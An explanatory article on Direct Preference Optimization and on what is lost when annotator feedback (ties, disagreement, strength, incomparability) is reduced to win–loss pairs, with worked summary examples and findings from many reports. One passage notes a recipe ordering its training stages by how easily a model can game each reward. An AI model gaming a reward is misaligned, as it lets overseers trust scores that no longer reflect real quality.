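# Preference optimisation for language models when preferences are not a single ranking

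## How DPO learns from a preference ordering

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness, tone and the right amount of detail. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

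DPO assumes that each response to a prompt has one hidden score and that people tend to pick the response with the higher score. These scores put the responses in a single ranking. Real judgements often don't follow this pattern. People call two responses equally good, decline to compare them, or disagree because they want different things, and a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. How DPO handles such judgements depends on the details of the method, which a small example can show.

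### From judgements to a policy

Suppose the prompt is an article with a request to summarise it, and the model has written three summaries: a short one of one sentence, a medium one of a paragraph, and a long one of a page that covers every point. An annotator sees two of them and marks the better one. The training data stores this choice as a triple of prompt, winner and loser, such as (article, medium, long). It doesn't include why the annotator preferred the winner or by how much.

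AI judges now do much of this work, and the format of their answers matters. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries, they asked for a one-sentence explanation followed by only "A" or "B", so the judge could not report a tie. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report of an open Swiss model family, instead describe a judge that scores each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They average the four scores and keep the best and worst responses as a training pair. If the three summaries averaged 4.0 (short), 4.5 (medium) and 2.5 (long), the pair would be medium over long, and the short summary would not be used.

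Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, uses such pairs to train a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. First, a separate network called the reward model learns to give each response y to prompt x a number, r(x, y), so that winners get higher numbers than losers. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that scored well. The language model is a *policy*, π(y | x), meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the same model before preference training.

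All this takes a lot of computation. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training. It also needs a "critic" model to estimate the reward a response is likely to receive (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). DPO removes the reward model, the critic and the sampling.

### The derivation

The first ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. The chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

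P(medium ≻ long) = σ(r(medium) − r(long)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to". Suppose the hidden scores are 1 for the medium summary, 0.5 for the short one and 0 for the long one. Then people pick medium over long 73% of the time. They pick medium over short 62% of the time, and short over long at the same rate. Adding ten to all three scores changes none of these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

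Bradley–Terry treats disagreement as noise around a shared score, so the closer two scores are, the closer the choice is to a coin flip. The human study by Rafailov and colleagues appears to fit this pattern. Raters agreed with each other on 65% of comparisons when the two systems were close in quality, and on 87% when one was much worse. But two groups of readers with stable, opposite tastes would also produce low agreement, and Bradley–Terry gives the same probability in both cases.

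Next comes the objective that RLHF maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Both averages are over responses that π generates. The first is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, and because without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

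This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns it into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r / β. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and π_r minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_r.

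Suppose the model could write only these three summaries, with reference probabilities of 0.20 for the short, 0.30 for the medium and 0.50 for the long. With the scores above and β = 0.5, the best policy writes the medium summary with probability 0.68, the short with 0.17 and the long with 0.15. With β = 0.1, the probability of the medium summary rises above 0.99. When β is small, even a modest difference in score makes the lower-scoring summaries very unlikely.

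In the toy, Z(x) is a sum of three terms. For a real model it runs over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute, and for that reason the closed-form solution had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written in terms of two policies:

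P(medium ≻ long) = σ(β · log(π_r(medium | x) / π_ref(medium | x)) − β · log(π_r(long | x) / π_ref(long | x)))

The quantity β · log(π / π_ref) is the *implicit reward* of a response: how much more likely the policy has become to write it than the reference policy was, on a log scale and times β. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π_r and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l the loss is

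L = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

averaged over the data. Training is ordinary classification, with the language model doubling as its own reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn, so long as the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form β · log(π / π_ref). The result applies only to preferences that a reward function can describe.

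### One pair in numbers

The table gives the loss for the record "medium beats long" at the start of training and for three policies that training might produce. It uses the toy reference probabilities and β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation (their default elsewhere was 0.1).

| Policy: short / medium / long | Implicit reward of medium minus long | P(medium ≻ long) | Loss | Weight on the update |
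|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 / 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.521 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.851 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.470 | 0.38 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. The long summary's higher initial probability (0.50 against 0.30) doesn't affect this loss, because DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. In the second row, the policy has moved 0.15 of probability from the long summary to the medium one, and the loss falls.

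The update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, scaled by β times the weight in the last column. The weight is σ of the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's, so it is largest for pairs that the policy currently has the wrong way round, as in the third row. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The fourth row has the lowest loss, even though the medium summary has become less likely than at the start. The losing summary's probability fell further, and the freed probability went to the short summary, which this record doesn't cover. This can happen because a preference pair constrains the gap between two responses but not how likely each one is.

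In the first experiments, DPO compared well with RLHF using PPO. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The experiments used small models, with at most six billion parameters.

### Full rankings and other orderings

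An annotator might rank all three summaries at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of the three, then the better of the two that are left. At each step a response's chance is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for everything still available. For medium ≻ short ≻ long, with scores 1, 0.5 and 0:

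P = [e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + e⁰)] · [e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e⁰)] ≈ 0.51 · 0.62 ≈ 0.32

This is the most likely of the six possible rankings, and the reverse ranking has a probability of 0.07. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues show that implicit rewards can replace the scores here too, because Z(x) cancels within each fraction. The result is a version of DPO that trains on whole rankings.

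Both models start from one score per response. The table lists the kinds of ordering that feedback can contain and shows whether such a score can represent each one.

| Kind of ordering | Example with the summaries | Can one score represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total order: every response is strictly above or below every other | medium ≻ short ≻ long | Yes |
| Ranking with ties: some responses are equally good | medium first, short and long level | Yes, with equal scores |
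| Partial order: consistent, but some pairs have no ranking | medium ≻ long, with short unranked against both | No |
| Conflicting orders: several people or criteria, each with an ordering (a *preference profile*) | one reader has short ≻ medium ≻ long, another long ≻ medium ≻ short | No |
| Cycle: the preferences lead back to where they began | short ≻ medium, medium ≻ long, long ≻ short | No |

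Bradley–Terry can fail to fit preferences even when they form a total order, because it also requires their log-odds to add up. If medium beats short 62% of the time and short beats long 62% of the time, medium must beat long 73% of the time. If medium instead beat long 95% of the time, the ranking would be the same, but the model would not fit.

Bradley–Terry can represent a tie only partly, by giving both summaries equal scores. Each summary then has a 50% chance of winning, but the model has no outcome in which the annotator answers "neither".

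A tie also differs from *incomparability*, which a partial order allows. If the short and long summaries are tied, they are judged equally good, so a slight improvement to either should make it the better one. They are incomparable when no ranking of them is given or justified, perhaps because nobody compared them, or because one is quick to read, the other is complete, and there is no rule for weighing speed against completeness. A slight improvement to either then doesn't determine which is better. Scores cannot leave two summaries incomparable. If the medium summary is preferred to the long one and the short one is unranked, the short one's score must still be above both, between them, below both or equal to one of them. Any of these scores is consistent with the recorded preferences but adds a judgement that nobody made.

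When readers rank summaries in conflicting orders, scores can at best match the proportion of readers who prefer each summary in a pair. If half the readers prefer short to medium and medium to long, and the other half hold the reverse order, every pair splits evenly. Three equal scores then fit the data perfectly, even though no reader thinks the summaries are equally good.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators hold the orders short ≻ medium ≻ long, medium ≻ long ≻ short and long ≻ short ≻ medium. Two of the three prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short. This is called a *cyclic majority*. No set of scores can reproduce it, because short would need a higher score than itself. Given the first two majorities, the Bradley–Terry model implies that short beats long 80% of the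 time, but only 33% of the annotators prefer short to long.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

DPO began as a replacement for the reinforcement learning stage. It is now one of several stages in post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text, and many recipes leave it out. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Open recipes of 2024 settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning became the main component, and in 2026 developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one.

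*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, keeps the 2024 order of training stages. On a set of ten benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. A separate test shows more clearly that the gain from DPO came from the contrast between better and worse responses. Further fine-tuning on the winning responses alone lowered a development model's score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The winning responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the losing ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without anyone judging which was better.

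Others apply DPO last. *Ministral 3* (2026), on small models from the French company Mistral, describes an online form in which the current policy generates both candidates and a reward model compares them. This stage follows fine-tuning for the ordinary models. For the reasoning models, it follows reinforcement learning and is meant to improve their conversation. Xu and colleagues also apply DPO after reinforcement learning, and report that the average on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller Apertus model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The smaller model's scores were still rising when its reinforcement learning run ended, so a longer run might have produced part of its gain.

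Other models learn preferences through RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) runs RLHF as a separate stage after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), trains on both kinds of reward together. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) list six reinforcement learning stages followed by RLHF, with no DPO stage. They explain the order by how easily a model can game each reward. RLHF comes last because, they say, a judge's opinion of open-ended writing is the easiest to game.

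Developers may skip preferences altogether when a program can check every answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing verifiable rewards over RLHF, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes skipping preferences as common for reasoning and agent work. No program can check whether the medium summary is better than the long one, so training on such tasks still depends on someone's ordering of the responses.

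## What is lost when feedback is reduced to one ordering

Annotators often supply more than the winner and loser that DPO needs. They may rank several responses, score each one on several criteria, say how strongly they prefer one, or report that they have no preference. Developers convert this feedback into pairs before training, and each step of the conversion discards information. The table shows the usual steps for the three article summaries.

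| Step | Feedback | What training receives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top and bottom of a ranking | medium ≻ short ≻ long | medium ≻ long | The place of the short summary |
| Average the criteria | Speed and completeness: short 5 and 1, long 2 and 5 | long ≻ short (3.5 against 3.0) | The short summary's large advantage in speed |
| Replace several annotators with a majority label | Three prefer short, two prefer long | short ≻ long | The minority and its size |
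| Force a choice | "Equal" or "cannot say" | short ≻ long, or the reverse | The absence of a preference |
| Drop the strength | Short is "slightly better" | short ≻ long | Whether the preference was slight or strong |

A developer can preserve one person's ranking of three summaries by storing every pair in it: medium over short, short over long and medium over long. Pooling many people's pairs without recording who gave each one doesn't preserve the group's rankings. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two populations. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank short first, medium second and long last, and the other half hold the reverse ranking. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but if people picked the best of the three, the medium summary would get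 a third of the votes in the first population and none in the second.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that, for any k, two populations can give identical answers to all questions about k or fewer options and still differ on questions about k + 1. This is why some methods for finding groups of annotators need rankings of three or more responses. The exception is when all the rankings come from one Plackett–Luce model, because the answers about pairs then determine the answers about larger sets. A developer who assumes that model therefore also assumes that pooling the pairs loses no information.

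Averaging scores across criteria hides conflicts between them, and such conflicts are common. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five criteria. Raters judged 20.8% of the responses they found emotionally aware to be toxic and 33.5% to be stereotypically biased. An average also fixes the weight of each criterion, and readers may disagree about those weights. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that when readers compared texts from frontier models, agreement between them was barely above chance. It attributes this to readers weighting the dimensions of psychological depth differently, not to random error, but the texts were also close in quality, which by itself lowers agreement. Mistakes in a combined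 score can also go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, notes that correcting a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA reduced several annotators' judgements to one score for each of the roughly 40,000 comparisons in its open dataset of the same name. The team collected three to five judgements per comparison, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators could not call two responses equal. They could say that neither response was valid, but the team dropped any comparison that received even one such answer. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even these differed by more than two points, and rounded their average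 to a whole number.

Suppose five readers compare the short summary with the long one and answer −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest answers average −1.67, which rounds to −2, or "short is better". This result omits the two readers who preferred the long summary, one of them strongly. If three readers instead answer −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to zero. The dataset then lists the summaries as equal, though none of the readers rated them equal. The team left such pairs out when it trained reward models.

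Filtering out disagreement accounts for part of the high agreement that preference datasets report. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that removing outliers and the tasks with the widest spread raised Cohen's kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, to 0.843. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the researchers and their data vendor excluded about half of all annotations, although it recognises that annotators can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding of the task.

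Developers can store the share of votes instead of the majority label, which at least records the size of the minority. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. An evenly split panel then gets the same label, 0.5, as a panel in which everyone answered "tie".

People use a neutral option when they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to their personal memories and the other without. They chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements. A forced choice would have recorded each of these as a win for one answer.

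### What win–loss labels can identify

Suppose the labels for the short summary against the long one split 50/50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer can infer from such labels when each is a forced choice and the annotators are anonymous. In their model, a person's underlying response to a comparison is +1 for the short summary, −1 for the long one, or 0 for no strict preference. The zero covers ties, abstentions and incomparability. A person may respond differently on different occasions, so each has an average response, m, and some chance of responding 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

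- **Average direction, μ**, is the mean of m over all people. It is 1 if everyone always prefers the short summary and 0 if the two sides balance.
- **Persistent disagreement, v** (τ in the paper's notation), is the variance of m between people. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic each person is.
- **Non-binary mass, α**, is the average chance of responding 0.

Suppose also that people with no preference answer a forced choice by tossing a fair coin. The chance of a label in favour of the short summary is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither v nor α appears in this formula, so more labels give a better estimate of μ and no information about how the disagreement arose. Every combination with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and v ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the labels equally well. At μ = 0 these combinations include three very different populations:

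| Population | v | α | Labels for short | Two people differ | One person asked twice differs | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and wavers between the two | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer short, half always prefer long | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

From these labels alone, DPO would learn equal implicit rewards for the two summaries in all three cases. But a developer would probably want to treat the cases differently, by averaging out the wavering, giving the two camps different summaries, or asking the indifferent people a better question. With more responses in the data, what DPO learns from a mixed population is linked to Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the comparison data.

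Asking the same person twice recovers v. Two labels of +1 or −1 have a product of 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + v. Subtracting the two chances gives

P(two people differ) − P(one person differs from themselves) = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − v)/2 = v/2

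Wavering adds equally to the chance that two readers disagree and the chance that one reader asked twice gives different answers, so subtracting the second from the first removes it. If half the readers pick the short summary 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, two readers disagree in 50% of cases and one reader asked twice gives different answers in 18%. The gap is 0.32, so v is 0.64.

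The share of people who use an abstain option gives α directly. But a single option can't separate ties from incomparability, so annotators would need two buttons. Repeated forced choices leave α unknown, and a single round with an abstain option leaves v unknown, so estimating both requires repeats as well as an abstain option.

Assuming a fair coin is optimistic. If people with no preference lean towards one side, the average label becomes μ + cα, where c measures the lean from −1 to 1, and even μ can no longer be recovered from the labels. If everyone were indifferent but picked the longer summary 70% of the time when forced to choose, the labels would be indistinguishable from those of a population that really prefers long summaries, and DPO would train the policy to write longer ones.

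Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data generated from their own model. Each simulated comparison had 512 anonymous labels, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option. Their rule needed both the repeated pairs and the abstain-option answers to reliably sort comparisons into those to average, those to personalise and those to ask about again. Datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference have three to five labels per comparison, far too few for this. A developer could still estimate the average v across a whole dataset, because the subtraction also works on averages.

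That estimate would depend on the repeated answers being independent, since a person who remembers the earlier answer and gives it again would make v look larger than it is. A high v also doesn't show that people hold different values, because it would be just as high if they read the instructions in two different ways and each person stuck to one reading.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only aggregated labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in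 MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

To find the causes, the researchers drew up a list of categories from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then applied it to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most frequent were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
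| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, so the choice was much like the one between the long and short summaries. Differences like this make it plausible that much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. But the researchers identified the causes by interpretation, and they agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Each judgement of a pair also came from a different annotator, so we can't tell from the data how many annotators would have given the same answer again.

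Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models give similar scores to two responses when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained a single-score model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from one to five. On new pairs, the average score gap for contested responses was closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and some the other, and 0.86 where most saw a tie.

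The size of the gap also didn't help identify strongly contested pairs. The team's single-score models did slightly worse than chance at this, even when trained on every individual label. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted a distribution of ratings for each response did better, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only slightly less accurate than a Bradley–Terry model at predicting which response annotators preferred (65.9% compared with 68.3%).

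AI judges can also treat disputed pairs like pairs with an agreed winner, even when they can declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 73.8% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed on a winner, but for only 42.6% of pairs they agreed were ties. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Developers who use such a judge to label training pairs would record one side's preference as the winner without knowing that people disagreed.

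Keeping raters' disagreement in the data can change what DPO learns. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on ratings of toxicity, once with every individual rating and once with majority labels. Using every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using majority labels. This comparison is hard to interpret because there were 5,475 individual ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, so majority voting also left far fewer training examples, which could explain part of the difference. In a separate test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than binary ones.

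A single winner can also mislead when people don't disagree, because several responses may be good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers. For each of 107 prompts on local topics, the researchers showed three responses to three participants from a pool of 20 Malaysians and asked whether each response was acceptable. In 70.1% of cases, a participant accepted more than one. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants.

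The 79% figure doesn't show that people converge on the same set of good answers. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. A more direct finding is that individuals often accept several responses, although someone who accepts two may still prefer one of them. A pair made from these two would record that preference accurately but omit that the loser was also acceptable, and DPO would still train the policy to favour the winner.

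Picking a single winner also distorted the apparent support for each response. Chua and colleagues labelled the responses to every prompt A, B and C. The A responses won 57 prompts, the B responses 36 and the C responses 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. B also had slightly more acceptances than A overall. The top place was tied on 44 prompts, so part of A's lead in wins may come from the tie-breaking rule.

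### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the information lost in these reductions may not be worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often answer without having a preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Survey researchers have documented both habits since the 1960s. If a person's answer changes from one day to the next, a method that preserves it is preserving chance variation.

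In two datasets, the same person rated identical or similar material more than once, and the scores sometimes differed widely. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, 20% of near-identical pairs got scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 17% of the ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

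Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical content different scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, four a problem with the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. All 44 cases came from ratings already known to be inconsistent, so these proportions don't describe annotations in general. The researchers expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better.

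This inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for noise that is biased in one direction. But if lenient people really are less consistent, removing inconsistent annotators also removes a point of view. The link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the scale, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

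The strength of a preference gives some indication of how stable it is. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, and they can't be used to estimate v because each participant judged answers to their own queries, which leaves no one else's judgements to compare.

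Wu tested how firmly people hold to their choices over a much shorter time. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice, but on some trials the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants missed the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected text. The swap partly tests memory for unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't show that the original choices were random.

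Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect reward models by swapping winners and losers in the training data. With 10% of labels swapped at random, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, which a developer could easily miss. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for winners and losers. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. The damage depended as much on which labels were wrong as on how many. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed what the models had learned, but swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. If people waver most on close pairs, as the repeated comparisons suggest, real label noise may do more damage than random swaps at the same rate.

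## Ties, preference strength and uncertain labels

An annotator who finds the medium and short summaries almost equally good may still have to choose one, and pick the medium. DPO then gets the same record as if the annotator had found the short summary useless. Its loss is −log σ(g), where the gap g is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so it favours widening the gap however large it already is.

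In the toy example, the reference policy is 1.5 times as likely to write the medium summary as the short one. With β = 0.5, a gap of 4 makes the trained policy about 4,500 times as likely to do so. Opposing votes on the same pair would stop the gap from growing, but most pairs have only one label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports 6,766 comparisons for 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2's preference data. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and other pairs affect the same network.

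In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a machine translation model with DPO only on pairs with a clear winner, then tested it on new pairs of almost equal quality. The model gave most of these pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, the reward gaps between the two translations averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.

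### Ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model include ties as an outcome. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold, t:

P(medium wins) = σ(g − t)

P(short wins) = σ(−g − t)

P(tie) = (exp(2t) − 1) · σ(g − t) · σ(−g − t)

Davidson (1970) kept the ratio of wins to losses that Bradley–Terry predicts and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

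P(medium wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g) + 2ν · exp(−g/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · exp(−g/2) · P(medium wins)

Here ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose t = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. In the toy example, the medium summary scores 0.5 higher than the short one. At that gap, the Rao–Kupper model gives a 35% chance that medium wins, 17% that short wins and 48% that they tie. Davidson's model gives 32%, 19% and 49%.

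To turn either model into a version of DPO, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the annotator recorded. The Rao–Kupper losses are

L(win) = −log σ(g − t)

L(tie) = −log σ(g − t) − log σ(−g − t) − log(exp(2t) − 1)

The tie loss is lowest when the gap is zero, so training on a tie shrinks the gap whichever summary is ahead. The win loss still keeps falling as the preferred summary's lead grows. Davidson's losses work in the same way, but on ties they push the gap towards zero less sharply.

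A zero gap suits equally good responses but not incomparable ones, because nobody has judged those to be equal. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming equality by putting tied and incomparable responses on the same layer of a preference graph and applying no loss between them.

Chen and colleagues tested the tie-aware losses on two translation tasks and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. When they added the ties to ordinary DPO's data as wins for the slightly better response, the policy stayed closer to the reference policy, but its output was worse at nearly every distance from the reference. The tie-aware losses avoided this drop and roughly matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs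 alone, while keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

Discarding ties, as the developers of Llama 3 did with similar responses, may therefore do little harm to quality. The tie losses clearly improved the recognition of ties. With β = 0.1, a Rao–Kupper classifier based on DPO's gaps identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. After training with the Rao–Kupper loss, it identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. However, no human had judged any of these pairs to be ties, and for the Reddit summaries, the researchers chose the ties using a DPO model's own gaps.

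Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, short for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, arrive at the same equations as Rao and Kupper but set t to 0.5. Equally good responses then tie only 24% of the time. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, of which between 0% and 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions, the Mistral scores were:

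| Share of ties in the training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO did best with no ties, so its advantage here must come from the threshold in the win loss. The Llama model did best with 20% ties. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, adding 17% ties raised TODO's accuracy on held-out pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. But both methods' MT-Bench scores rose with these ties, DPO's from 5.50 to 5.71 and TODO's from 5.52 to 5.83. The benefit of training on ties seems to depend on the model and the data.

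### Strength of preference

The threshold in the win loss is the same for every pair. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, replace it with an offset, δ, that depends on how much better the winner is. Their method is called ODPO, and its loss is

L = −log σ(g − δ)

The offset increases with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. In the main experiments, it is the logarithm of that difference. If people rate summaries from one to seven, a difference of three points gives an offset of 1.10, and a difference of one point gives an offset of 0, as in ordinary DPO. With finer scores, the difference can be less than one, which makes the offset negative.

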